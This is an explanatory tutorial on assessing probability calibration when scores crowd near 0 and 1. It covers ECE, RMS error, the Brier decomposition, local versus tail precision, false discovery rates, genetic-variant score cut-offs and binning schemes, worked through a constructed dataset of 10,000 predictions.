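# How to check whether predicted probabilities are calibrated when most scores lie near 0 or 1

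## What calibration means and why scores near 0 and 1 make it hard to check

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to events match how often those events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, and if her forecasts match equally well at 10 per cent, 95 per cent and every other probability she gives. Meteorologists were making this check by 1920. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from that year that sorts 123 weather forecasts into ten classes and compares each class with the share of days on which it rained. The same comparison is now used for spam filters, image classifiers and language models. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on a probability, for instance by sending every answer with a probability under 0.9 to a human reviewer.

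The score q is the probability that the model gives to an event, and the label y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, define perfect calibration as P(y=1 | q) = q for every q. The calibration curve is the left-hand side of this equation, the true frequency of the event as a function of the score. On a plot with scores on the horizontal axis and frequencies on the vertical axis, the curve of a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Scores are too high where the curve is below the diagonal and too low where it is above.

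Calibration can't be checked on a single prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of two predictions with a score of 0.7, one of which comes true. The true one differs from its label by 0.3 and the false one by 0.7, but neither difference shows that the model is miscalibrated, because a score of 0.7 allows for both outcomes. If seven out of ten predictions at 0.7 come true, the ten are perfectly calibrated as a set. Scores usually have many decimal places, so two predictions seldom have exactly the same score, and in practice calibration checks group predictions with similar scores into bins.

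### Which event the score is about

For a yes/no outcome such as rain or spam, the model gives one score, q. The opposite outcome has score 1 − q, which adds no information, so there is little choice about which score to check.

Calibration can be defined in more than one way for a model that picks one answer out of several. The most common way is to score only the model's top answer, so the event is "this answer is right" and q is the model's confidence in that answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, under which 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. It is also the natural definition for a language model that answers a question and then states how sure it is.

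Alternatively, one can score every class and treat each as a separate yes/no event. Nguyen and O'Connor do this for part-of-speech tagging, where a model assigns each word one of 47 tags, such as noun or verb. Their test text has 33,306 words, which gives 1,565,382 pairs of score and label. Only one pair in 47 has the label 1.

A stricter form of calibration requires the predicted probabilities for all classes to be jointly correct. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) argues for this standard in safety-critical uses, and Lane explains that the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences as well as on the most likely one. This standard is hard to check by binning when there are many classes because, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, the number of bins becomes prohibitive and most of them stay empty.

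The choice of event changes the measured calibration error. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 30 predictions over three classes, using five equal bins. The average gap between score and frequency is 0.187 if the event is "class 1", 0.212 if it is "the top answer is right", and 0.179 when averaged over the three classes, taking each as the event in turn. A calibration figure is therefore incomplete without its event. The choice also affects whether scores gather near 0 or 1. A confident model's top answers mostly score near 1, while scoring every class adds many scores near 0 for the classes it rejects.

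### From the curve to a single number

A reliability diagram estimates the calibration curve from a finite sample. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, computes the average score and the observed frequency of true cases in each bin, and plots one against the other. A bin's gap is its average score minus its observed frequency, so a positive gap means the model overestimated the probability.

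Two averages of the gaps are in common use. For bin i, let nᵢ be the number of predictions, sᵢ the average score and fᵢ the observed frequency, and let N be the number of predictions in all. Then

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) · |sᵢ − fᵢ|

RMS calibration error = √( Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) · (sᵢ − fᵢ)² )

ECE stands for expected calibration error, though Silva Filho and colleagues prefer "estimated" because it is calculated from a sample. It is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps first, so large gaps count more, and on the same bins it is never smaller than the ECE. Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure. The RMS version is also common for language models. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compute it over 20 equal-width bins and cite Humanity's Last Exam,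 a benchmark of very hard questions, as a prominent example of its use.

Both formulas estimate the true calibration error, the value that unlimited data and no binning would give. In a finite sample, the ECE of a well-calibrated model tends to be too high, because chance alone creates gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

### Calibrated and useless

A low calibration error does not make a model informative. The clearest way to see why is to take apart the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and label:

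Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q − y)²

Lower is better, and the formula needs no bins. Now take all predictions that share one score q, and let p be the fraction of them that come true. Their average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and multiplying out gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average of (q − p)² over all predictions is the calibration part of the Brier score, and its square root is the RMS calibration error as Nguyen and O'Connor define it. The average of p(1 − p) is the refinement part, which measures how much the scores mix true and false cases. It is at its worst, 0.25, when half of the predictions at each score come true, and falls to zero when the predictions at each score are either all true or all false.

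A model that ignores its input and always predicts the base rate, the overall share of true cases, can have an ECE of 0. Flach's tutorial *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration* uses an example of 30 cases, 20 of them true. A constant score of 2/3 then has an ECE of exactly 0 and a Brier score of 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222, all of it refinement loss. A second model gives 0.9 to the correct class every time. It classifies every case correctly, but its ECE is 0.1 because each score is 0.1 away from the observed frequency of 1 or 0. Its Brier score is 0.01, all of it calibration loss. Choosing by ECE would therefore favor the constant model, even though it can't distinguish true cases from false ones.

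A language model can likewise achieve zero calibration error by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though right and wrong answers then get identical scores. Matta and colleagues show this for RMS calibration error, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows it for ECE.

The Brier score measures more than calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts 200 four-choice questions to 15 language models and ranks their calibration chiefly by Brier score. Its baseline is a guesser who says "25 per cent" every time and has a Brier score of 0.1875. That guesser is perfectly calibrated, so the score consists entirely of the refinement term, 0.25 × 0.75. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the baseline, and the best reached 0.103. The ranking is informative, but it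 mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score alone does not show how much each contributes.

### Ten thousand constructed predictions

The running example is a made-up set of 10,000 predictions, divided into six groups. The counts are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Score range | Predictions | Mean score | True cases | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of predictions × size of gap |
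|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.02 | 6,000 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.00300 |
| 0.02–0.1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00100 |
| 0.1–0.5 | 400 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.00200 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 400 | 0.70 | 220 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.00600 |
| 0.9–0.98 | 700 | 0.95 | 630 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.00350 |
| 0.98–1 | 1,500 | 0.995 | 1,485 | 0.99 | +0.005 | 0.00075 |

The last column adds up to 0.01625, so the ECE over these six groups is 0.016. The squared gaps, weighted the same way, add up to 0.00120, so the RMS error is the square root of that, 0.035. The RMS error is more than twice the ECE mostly because of the 400 predictions between 0.5 and 0.9, which are 4 per cent of the data but account for 37 per cent of the ECE and 75 per cent of the squared error.

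The model is informative as well as nearly calibrated. If every prediction equaled its group's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.038, with 0.001 from calibration and 0.037 from refinement. A model that always predicted the base rate of 0.2555 (2,555 true cases in 10,000) would have a calibration term of zero but a Brier score of 0.190.

Of the 10,000 predictions, 92 per cent lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, and three quarters lie within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

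### Why models produce such scores

A good model should produce some of this crowding. Refinement improves when false cases get scores near 0 and true cases get scores near 1, so a calibrated model that separates the cases well will have most of its scores near 0 or 1.

When an event is rare, most of a calibrated model's scores must be low, because their average equals the base rate. If the event happens once in a thousand cases, the average score is 0.001, so at most one prediction in a hundred can have a score of 0.1 or more.

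Having many candidate answers also pushes most scores toward 0. The 47 tag probabilities for a word add up to 1, so at most nine of them can exceed 0.1, whatever the model has learned. Language models choose the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a far longer list. *Full-ECE* (2024) puts the typical number of candidates in the hundreds of thousands, so nearly all of them must have scores very close to 0.

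Training also pushes scores toward 0 and 1, and it can make them more extreme than the true probabilities. The usual training loss for a classifier is −log q, where q is the score of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network gets almost all its training examples right, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. Raising the score of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without improving accuracy. It is less clear how much this explains overconfidence in general. Lane cites work that finds some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. Lane also cites work in which some recent large networks are among the best calibrated.

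Training can also make language models overconfident. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, commonly gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets none. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this right-or-wrong scoring as a root cause of misplaced confidence. In support of this, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that adding a Brier term to the reward substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high.

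The crowding can be extreme when a model states its confidence in words. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small language models 524 trivia questions and had them give a percentage after each answer. On average, the models stated at least 95 per cent confidence for 91.7 per cent of their readable answers, although most of the models got only 59 to 76 per cent of the questions right. Cacioli used one bare prompt, and a different prompt or a larger model might give better results. In *ConfidenceBench*, the stated confidences of Claude Opus 4.6 covered the whole scale, while those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model with the worst Brier score, were near 25 per cent or between 80 and 100.

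### What the crowding does to the check

The usual ten bins of equal width would put 9,200 of the constructed predictions in the two end bins and leave 800 for the other eight. One remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

A wide end slice can make a model that overestimates appear to underestimate. The slice from 0.9 to 1 holds 2,200 predictions with an average score of 0.981, of which 96.1 per cent came true, so the model overestimates there by about 0.02. Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its slice instead of at the average score, which Silva Filho and colleagues warn against. The middle of this slice is 0.95, so a point plotted there with a frequency of 0.961 lies above the diagonal, and the model appears to underestimate.

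Near 0 and 1, the gap between the average score and the observed frequency may be poorly measured even in a large bin, because nearly all the labels are the same and the result depends on a handful of cases. The 1,500 predictions above 0.98 have an average score of 0.995, so we would expect seven or eight to be false, but 15 are. With eight fewer false ones, the gap would have been slightly negative.

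Gaps near 0 and 1 are small by construction but can still be serious. The model gives its 6,000 lowest predictions an average probability of 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent of them come true. That is twice the predicted rate, but a gap of only 0.005. Among predictions above 0.98, 1 per cent do not come true, against a predicted 0.5 per cent. This doubled failure rate is the error that matters to a user who acts only on scores that high, but it contributes only 0.00075 to an ECE of 0.016.

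## Local precision and tail precision

A common way to test a model is to set a threshold and count how many of the predictions at or above it are true. In the constructed data, 2,600 predictions have a score of 0.5 or more, and 2,335 of them, or 90 per cent, are true. This figure is an average over all scores from 0.5 to 1, so it does not show that the scores are calibrated, because calibration concerns the predictions at each score.

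Local precision is the fraction of true cases among predictions with scores close to a given value. Plotting it against the score q gives the calibration curve, P(y=1 | q). Tail precision at a threshold t is the fraction of true cases among all predictions with scores of t or more, P(y=1 | q ≥ t). In machine-learning papers, the precision plotted against recall is tail precision. Recall is the fraction of all true cases that have scores of t or more.

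### Getting from one to the other

Suppose that n(s) predictions have the score s and that a fraction L(s) of them are true. Then n(s) · L(s) true cases have that score. For the tail precision T(t), add up the true cases at every score from t upward and divide by the number of predictions there:

T(t) = Σ n(s) · L(s) / Σ n(s), with both sums over all s ≥ t

Tail precision is therefore an average of local precision, weighted by the number of predictions at each score. For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums and the density of predictions replaces n(s).

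Subtraction gets back from tail precision to local precision. Let N(t) be the number of predictions with scores of t or more, and K(t) the number of those that are true. The predictions from a up to b are the ones that N(a) includes and N(b) leaves out, so their local precision is

L(a, b) = (K(a) − K(b)) / (N(a) − N(b))

For the group from 0.5 to 0.9, this gives (2,335 − 2,115) / (2,600 − 2,200) = 220/400 = 0.55. The mean score in that group is 0.70.

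| Threshold | Predictions at or above it | True cases | Tail precision | Local precision just above it | Mean score just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,500 | 1,485 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 2,200 | 2,115 | 0.961 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 2,335 | 0.898 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 2,435 | 0.812 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 2,495 | 0.624 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,555 | 0.256 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

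"Just above" means between that threshold and the next higher one in the table.

Readers can do the same subtraction with published tail precisions if the counts are public too, but rounding limits how precise the result can be. If we knew only that the tail precisions were 0.90 on 2,600 cases and 0.96 on 2,200, the local precision between 0.5 and 0.9 could be anything from 0.51 to 0.63. The range would be wider for a narrower slice of scores.

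### Why good tail precision does not establish calibration

The 400 predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 make up only 15 per cent of those above 0.5. Another 58 per cent have scores above 0.98, where 99 per cent come true. If w is the share of the predictions above a that lie between a and b, then

T(a) = T(b) + w · (L(a, b) − T(b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, this is 0.961 + 0.154 × (0.55 − 0.961) = 0.898. The local precision of the middle group is 0.41 lower than the tail precision above it, but including the group lowers the tail precision by only 0.06. If the group had been perfectly calibrated, 280 of its 400 predictions would have been true instead of 220, and the tail precision would have been 0.92. If all 400 had been false, the tail precision would still have been 0.81.

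Tail precision at 0.5 depends only on how many of the 2,600 predictions are true, not which ones. Suppose 90 per cent came true at every score above 0.5. Scores of 0.7 would be much too low and scores of 0.995 much too high, but the tail precision would be the same.

The values of the scores don't matter either, as long as their order stays the same. If we squared every score, 0.7 would become 0.49 and 0.95 would become 0.90, so a calibrated model would no longer be calibrated. But the same 2,600 predictions would still rank highest, now above a threshold of 0.25, and 2,335 of them would still be true.

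The tail precision of 0.90 is below the average score in the tail, 0.94, so the scores there are too high on average. Comparing the precision with the threshold of 0.5 instead would wrongly suggest that the model is underconfident. The 2,600 scores add up to 2,437.5 expected true cases, 102.5 more than the actual number, and the 400 predictions in the middle group account for 60 of the excess. Comparing precision with the average score can still miss errors, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low.

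If tail precision is clearly below the threshold t, some scores above t are too high. The scores in the tail average at least t, so if they were calibrated, tail precision would also be at least t, apart from sampling noise. A tail precision above t doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated.

The same thing happens at the low end of the scale. Of the 7,400 predictions below 0.5, only 3 per cent are true, but among the 400 between 0.1 and 0.5, 25 per cent are. The 6,000 predictions below 0.02 bring the average down, so it could falsely reassure someone who plans to discard everything below 0.5.

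### A parser with both kinds of precision

Keith, Blodgett and O'Connor named the distinction in *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* (2018), while testing a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency parse links each word to the word that governs it, and each link is called an edge. Some sentences allow more than one parse. One of their examples can mean either that a woman uses a telescope to see a man or that she sees a man who has a telescope.

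Parsers typically return one parse per sentence. Keith and colleagues instead had the parser choose each step at random, using its own probabilities, and drew 100 parses for each of 2,002 English sentences. An edge's score is the share of the 100 parses that contain it. In the telescope sentence, the edges for the two readings scored 0.72 and 0.28.

They then compared the edges with the correct parses in a hand-annotated collection. Of the edges scoring at least 0.9, 94.2 per cent were correct, which is the tail precision. For local precision they used Nguyen and O'Connor's adaptive bins, each with at least 5,000 items. One bin ran from 0.42 to 0.78 and had an average score near 0.60, but only 52.8 per cent of its edges were correct.

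In a footnote, Keith and colleagues say that the 0.942 is the average local precision in several of the highest bins. They describe tail precision as the integral of local precision, but strictly it is that integral weighted by the density of predictions and divided by the share of predictions in the tail.

The two results are compatible. Someone who wants a clean list of edges can take everything above 0.9 and expect about six errors in a hundred. But when the task is to weigh two readings of one sentence, a score near 0.60 has meant a frequency closer to 0.53. That figure is only a rough guide, because the bin covers more than a third of the scale and its average may not hold at 0.45 or 0.75.

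In another example from the paper, tail precision alone shows the miscalibration. For chains of three edges, the tail precision at a threshold of 0.95 was 0.901. Calibrated scores would have given at least 0.95, so some of these scores were too high. At a score of 1, local and tail precision are the same because there are no higher scores to average in. Edges that appeared in all 100 parses had a score of 1, and 96.9 per cent of them were correct.

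Keith and colleagues judged the parser reasonably well calibrated, if slightly overconfident, and thought this remarkable because nobody had adjusted its probabilities.

### False discovery rates

Statisticians had already drawn this distinction for experiments that test thousands of hypotheses at once. A study may compare the activity of 6,000 genes in patients and healthy people and then list the genes that differ most. Some genes on the list will differ only by chance. These are false discoveries, and their expected share of the list is the false discovery rate.

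*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) defines two versions of this rate. Each gene has a z-value, which measures how strongly the two groups of people differ. The tail-area false discovery rate, Fdr(z), is the probability that a gene has no real difference, given that its z-value is z or more extreme. The local false discovery rate, fdr(z), is the same probability for a gene whose z-value is exactly z. Fdr(z) is the average of the local rate over all z-values from z outward. If the label is 1 for a real difference, tail precision is 1 − Fdr(z) and local precision is 1 − fdr(z).

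*Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) shows the two rates as slopes on one graph. For the constructed data, the same graph plots the number of true cases against the number of predictions, both counted from the highest score down. The tail precision at 0.5 is the slope of the straight line from the origin to (2,600, 2,335), which is 0.90. The local precision just above 0.5 is the slope of the last stretch, from (2,200, 2,115) to (2,600, 2,335), which is 0.55.

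In Efron's analysis of a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, the local rate is about twice the tail-area rate near the extremes. He also estimates the local rate from a single bin of 17 genes with z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. Theory predicts 2.68 genes with no real difference in that bin, so the local rate is about 2.68/17 = 0.16. A smooth curve fitted to all the genes gives 0.24 there, so the single-bin estimate is only a rough guide. In a calibration check, the labels show which predictions were false, so there is no need to calculate the expected number of false cases as Efron did.

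Researchers often report a q-value for each finding. *A statistical model-building perspective to identification of MS/MS spectra with PeptideProphet* (Ma, Vitek and Nesvizhskii, 2012) defines it as the lowest false discovery rate at which the finding would still make the list. The probability that a particular finding is false is called its posterior error probability, or local false discovery rate. People can easily mistake the q-value for this probability because each finding has its own q-value.

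A q-value makes a borderline finding look more reliable than it is, because it averages in all the stronger findings. In a leukemia study with 3,051 genes, Aubert, Bar-Hen and colleagues (2004, *Determination of the differentially expressed genes in microarray experiments using local FDR*) found that the gene ranked 438th had a q-value of 0.0078 but a local false discovery rate of 0.027, about three and a half times as high. They estimate the local rate from the difference between two cumulative counts, as in the subtraction above. The estimates for single genes vary so much that they have to be smoothed.

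The difference can be much larger. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) repeated a well-known set of simulations in which a standard procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5 per cent. In some settings, the last finding the procedure accepted was false more than 30 per cent of the time.

A cut-off on the local rate is correspondingly strict. *Improved results in proteomics* describes a test on proteins from *E. coli*, so any match to another organism had to be wrong. With a cut-off at a local rate of 5 per cent, only 0.5 per cent of accepted matches were to other organisms. The full error rate may have been higher, since this test can't detect a match to the wrong *E. coli* protein.

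### Which one to use

Tail precision suits a policy that treats everything above a cut-off the same way. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance* (Arora, Merugu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blocking fraudulent orders. The usual approach is to pick the cut-off that catches the most fraud while keeping precision above a set bound. The scores may be badly off, for instance because developers often leave many legitimate orders out of training, which makes the scores too high. The policy can still work, because developers choose the cut-off by the precision they observe on separate data.

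However, to catch as much as possible, this approach lowers the cut-off until the average falls to the bound, so the most confident predictions make up for poor ones near the cut-off. With a bound of 0.80, the cut-off for the constructed model could go down to 0.1, where the tail precision is 0.81, but only a quarter of the last 400 predictions added are true.

The decision to move a cut-off depends on local precision, because the move affects only the predictions between the old cut-off and the new one. Under a rule from Soloff and colleagues, a case is worth accepting if its probability of being false is at most 1/(1 + ω), where ω is the loss from accepting a false case divided by the gain from accepting a true one. With ω = 4, local precision must be at least 0.8. The next table applies this rule to the constructed data, counting +1 for each true case accepted and −4 for each false one.

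| Cut-off | Tail precision | Total gain | Gain from the group just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 1,425 | +1,425 |
| 0.9 | 0.961 | 1,775 | +350 |
| 0.5 | 0.898 | 1,275 | −500 |
| 0.1 | 0.812 | 175 | −1,100 |

Tail precision is above 0.8 at all four cut-offs, but the best cut-off is 0.9, and lowering it further reduces the total gain. If tail precision were exactly 0.8, the total gain would be zero, the same as accepting nothing. Someone who is content with a tail precision of 0.8 must therefore think that false cases do less harm than this calculation assumes.

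Judging a single case also requires local precision. If a reviewer is looking at an answer with a score of 0.7, knowing that 90 per cent of the answers above 0.5 are right is little help, because answers with scores near 0.7 are right about 55 per cent of the time. Estimating expected costs requires local precision too. If each wrong answer costs $10, the 400 predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 should, going by their scores, include 120 errors and cost $1,200, but they actually include 180 errors and cost $1,800.

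In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the paper, Efron agrees with a suggestion to use the tail-area rate to choose which findings to report and the local rate to show how certain each one is. Averaging the local rates over any group of findings gives the error rate for that group, as Stephens (2016) does in *False discovery rates*.

Tail precision can also change when calibration does not. Suppose the model is applied to harder material, and the number of predictions scoring above 0.98 drops from 1,500 to 300 while the other predictions above 0.5 stay the same. The tail precision at 0.5 falls from 0.90 to 0.82, even though the local precision at each score is unchanged. Anyone relying on a tail precision should measure it again when the mix of cases changes.

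### Cut-offs for disease-causing gene variants

Medical genetics has had trouble with cut-offs that work for lists but not for single cases. A missense variant is a change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some of these variants cause disease and many are harmless. Laboratories use prediction programs to help tell them apart, and program developers often recommend a cut-off beyond which a variant counts as damaging. Several programs were mainly meant to find candidates for further experiments, for which a good list is enough, but a laboratory has to judge the one variant found in a patient.

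In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) estimated the local precision of 13 programs that predict whether a missense variant causes disease. They slid a narrow window along each program's scores and calculated what share of the variants inside it were disease-causing. Their labeled data had too many disease-causing variants, so they adjusted the result to a realistic base rate of 4.4 per cent.

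Three of the most widely used programs failed this test at their developers' cut-offs. Even the weakest grade of evidence that a variant causes disease requires a probability of about 10 per cent. The odds ratios that Pejaver and colleagues report imply a probability of about 8 per cent at the cut-off for PolyPhen-2 and about 0.7 per cent at the cut-off of 20 for CADD. The CADD figure is lower than the base rate, so a score of 20 is evidence that a variant is harmless.

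*SMARCB1 missense mutants disrupt SWI/SNF complex stability and remodeling activity*, a 2026 study of variants in one gene, still uses that cut-off, counting CADD scores of 20 or more as potentially disease-causing. It calls the cut-off stringent because only the top 1 per cent of all possible single-letter changes in the genome reach it. But most possible changes do not alter a protein. Of the rare missense variants that Pejaver and colleagues examined, 65 per cent counted as damaging at this cut-off.

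The SMARCB1 study also uses AlphaMissense, a newer model from Google DeepMind, with its developers' cut-off of 0.564. The study says that the cut-off has an expected precision of 90 per cent and that the score is roughly the probability that the variant causes disease. Both can be true, because the first is about tail precision and the second is about local precision. If the scores are calibrated, a variant with a score of 0.57 has a 57 per cent chance of causing disease, even though 90 per cent of all the variants above the cut-off are expected to cause disease.

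Other researchers use stricter cut-offs for AlphaMissense than its developers do. *Large‐scale Whole‐Exome Sequencing Defines the Protein‐Coding Architecture of Retinal Structure, Visual Function* raises the cut-off to 0.8, on the grounds that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are less reliably calibrated. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* uses thresholds based on the estimated probability at each score.

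Thresholds based on local precision can still fail for a particular gene if they come from data on many genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the gene MSH2, some score ranges of the program REVEL that counted as evidence of disease contained no excess of disease-causing variants.

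Correcting the thresholds has had a modest effect on diagnoses so far. Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, applied the new thresholds for eight programs to patients' variants that a Toronto hospital laboratory had classed as uncertain. A median of 5 per cent moved to a more definite class, nearly all of them to "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign". The scores are only one of several kinds of evidence used to classify a variant.

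## Fixed-width bins and equal-mass bins

An estimate of local precision depends on the bin boundaries. Fixed-width bins divide the probability scale into intervals of equal length, while equal-mass bins divide the sorted predictions into groups of equal size.

### How to build them

Fixed-width binning divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, usually 10, 15 or 20, and puts each prediction in the bin that contains its score. The ECE or the RMS error then combines the gaps from every bin that isn't empty.

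Conventions differ on which bin gets a score that falls exactly on an edge. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a score of exactly 0.9 in the bin below. *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (Marinho, 2026), the manual for an R package, puts it in the bin above when grouping scores for recalibration. The choice can matter for language models that state round percentages, but it hardly matters for scores with many decimals.

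For equal-mass bins, Nguyen and O'Connor give an algorithm with one setting, the target bin size β:

1. Sort the N predictions by score, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the list after every β predictions. The prediction in position k goes into bin ⌊(k − 1)/β⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
3. If the last bin holds fewer than β predictions, merge it with the bin before it.
4. Compute the gap in each bin.
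5. Combine the gaps into the RMS calibration error, weighting each bin by its size.

The ECE formula works on the same bins.

The weights are needed because the merged bin can be almost twice as large as the others. With 10,000 predictions and β = 1,500, six bins take 9,000 predictions and the remaining 1,000 join the sixth, which then holds 2,500. Because the predictions are sorted from lowest to highest, the oversized bin is always at the top of the scale, where someone who acts only on confident predictions most needs detail. Kong and colleagues avoid an oversized bin by choosing the number of bins and letting their sizes differ by at most one prediction.

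Nguyen and O'Connor illustrate their preference for equal-count bins with the part-of-speech tag for singular nouns, for which most words score near 0 or 1. They plotted calibration curves from the same scores using fixed bins 0.02 wide, fixed bins 0.1 wide, and bins of 1,000 predictions each. Both fixed-width curves had wide confidence intervals in places, so the true frequencies there were uncertain. The intervals were narrow with 1,000 predictions per bin. Narrowing the fixed bins from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the problem worse in the middle of the scale, because it spreads the same few predictions over five times as many bins.

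### Both schemes on the constructed data

The next table shows the 10,000 constructed predictions in ten fixed-width bins and in ten equal-mass bins. We assume that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 are evenly spread and that the gap is constant within each of the six original groups.

| Scheme | Bins | Scores covered | Predictions per bin | Gap in each bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width | 1 | 0–0.1 | 7,000 | −0.006 |
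| Fixed-width | 2–5 | 0.1–0.5 | about 100 | +0.05 |
| Fixed-width | 6–9 | 0.5–0.9 | about 100 | +0.15 |
| Fixed-width | 10 | 0.9–1 | 2,200 | +0.019 |
| Equal-mass | 1–6 | 0–0.02 | 1,000 | −0.005 |
| Equal-mass | 7 | 0.02–0.1 | 1,000 | −0.01 |
| Equal-mass | 8 | 0.1 to just above 0.9 | 1,000 | +0.09 |
| Equal-mass | 9 | just above 0.9 to about 0.99 | 1,000 | +0.028 |
| Equal-mass | 10 | about 0.99–1 | 1,000 | +0.005 |

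The eighth equal-mass bin holds all 800 predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 and the lowest 200 of those above 0.9. The expected number of true cases in the bin exceeds the actual number by 400 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.15 + 200 × 0.05 = 90, a gap of 0.09. On a reliability diagram, this bin is a single point with an average score of about 0.58 and a frequency of about 0.49. Someone deciding what to do with scores near 0.7 would conclude that the model overestimates by 0.09, when it overestimates by 0.15 there.

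Fixed-width bins show the 0.15 gap at four points, but each point is based on only 100 predictions. If the true frequency is 0.55, the observed frequency in a sample of 100 can easily be 0.50 or 0.60.

At the low end, the equal-mass bins are more informative because they separate two groups that the first fixed-width bin mixes. The event happens twice as often as predicted for the 6,000 lowest predictions, but the relative error is much smaller for the next 1,000. The fixed-width bin has an average score of 1.1 per cent and a frequency of 1.7 per cent across both groups.

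Despite these differences, the ECE is 0.016 under both schemes, the same as over the six original groups. Merging predictions does not change the ECE if the model errs in the same direction on all of them, as it does within every bin here. The RMS error falls from 0.035 over the six groups to 0.033 with fixed-width bins and 0.030 with equal-mass bins, because merging averages the largest gaps with smaller ones before squaring.

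### Arguments for and against each scheme

The main argument for equal-mass bins is that every bin holds the same number of predictions, so no point on the calibration plot is based on only a few cases. Fixed-width bins can't guarantee this. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins for this reason in a test with four-choice questions. If the four probabilities add up to 1, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.25, so the first two of ten fixed-width bins are always empty.

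How well fixed-width bins work depends on the model and the questions. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence and sorted the answers into ten fixed-width bins. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, which suits fixed-width bins. On GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that the models nearly always solve, Han and colleagues left out every bin with fewer than 30 answers. They also dropped two older models, o1 and o3-mini, from the plot because these tended to state 100 per cent confidence every time. Equal-mass bins would not have helped with those two, since sorting can't separate identical scores.

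A nearly empty bin has little effect on the ECE. If a bin holds five of 10,000 predictions and has a gap of 0.4, it adds only 0.0002. But such a bin can make the diagram misleading, because a point based on five predictions looks like any other unless the analyst prints the counts or error bars. It can also distort measures that ignore the counts, such as the largest gap in any bin.

Equal-mass bins don't give the middle of the scale any more influence on the ECE than fixed-width bins do, because every prediction has the same weight in both versions. The 7,000 constructed predictions below 0.1 make up 70 per cent of the total weight whether they sit in one bin or seven. Some papers still argue for equal-mass bins on the grounds that full bins dominate the ordinary ECE. *Socrates Loss* (2026), for example, says that bins with equal counts give a more balanced assessment. But with either kind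 of bin, an analyst who cares about the middle has to look at its gaps directly.

Fixed-width bins have the same edges for every model, so the frequencies of two models between scores of 0.8 and 0.9 can be compared directly. Equal-mass edges depend on the scores, so one model's eighth bin may run from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.6 to 0.95. The edges also move when one model is checked every month and its scores drift. Pooling the scores from all the models or months and computing equal-mass edges once provides a common set of edges. The bin counts for each model or month will no longer be exactly equal, but they will usually be closer to equal than with fixed-width bins.

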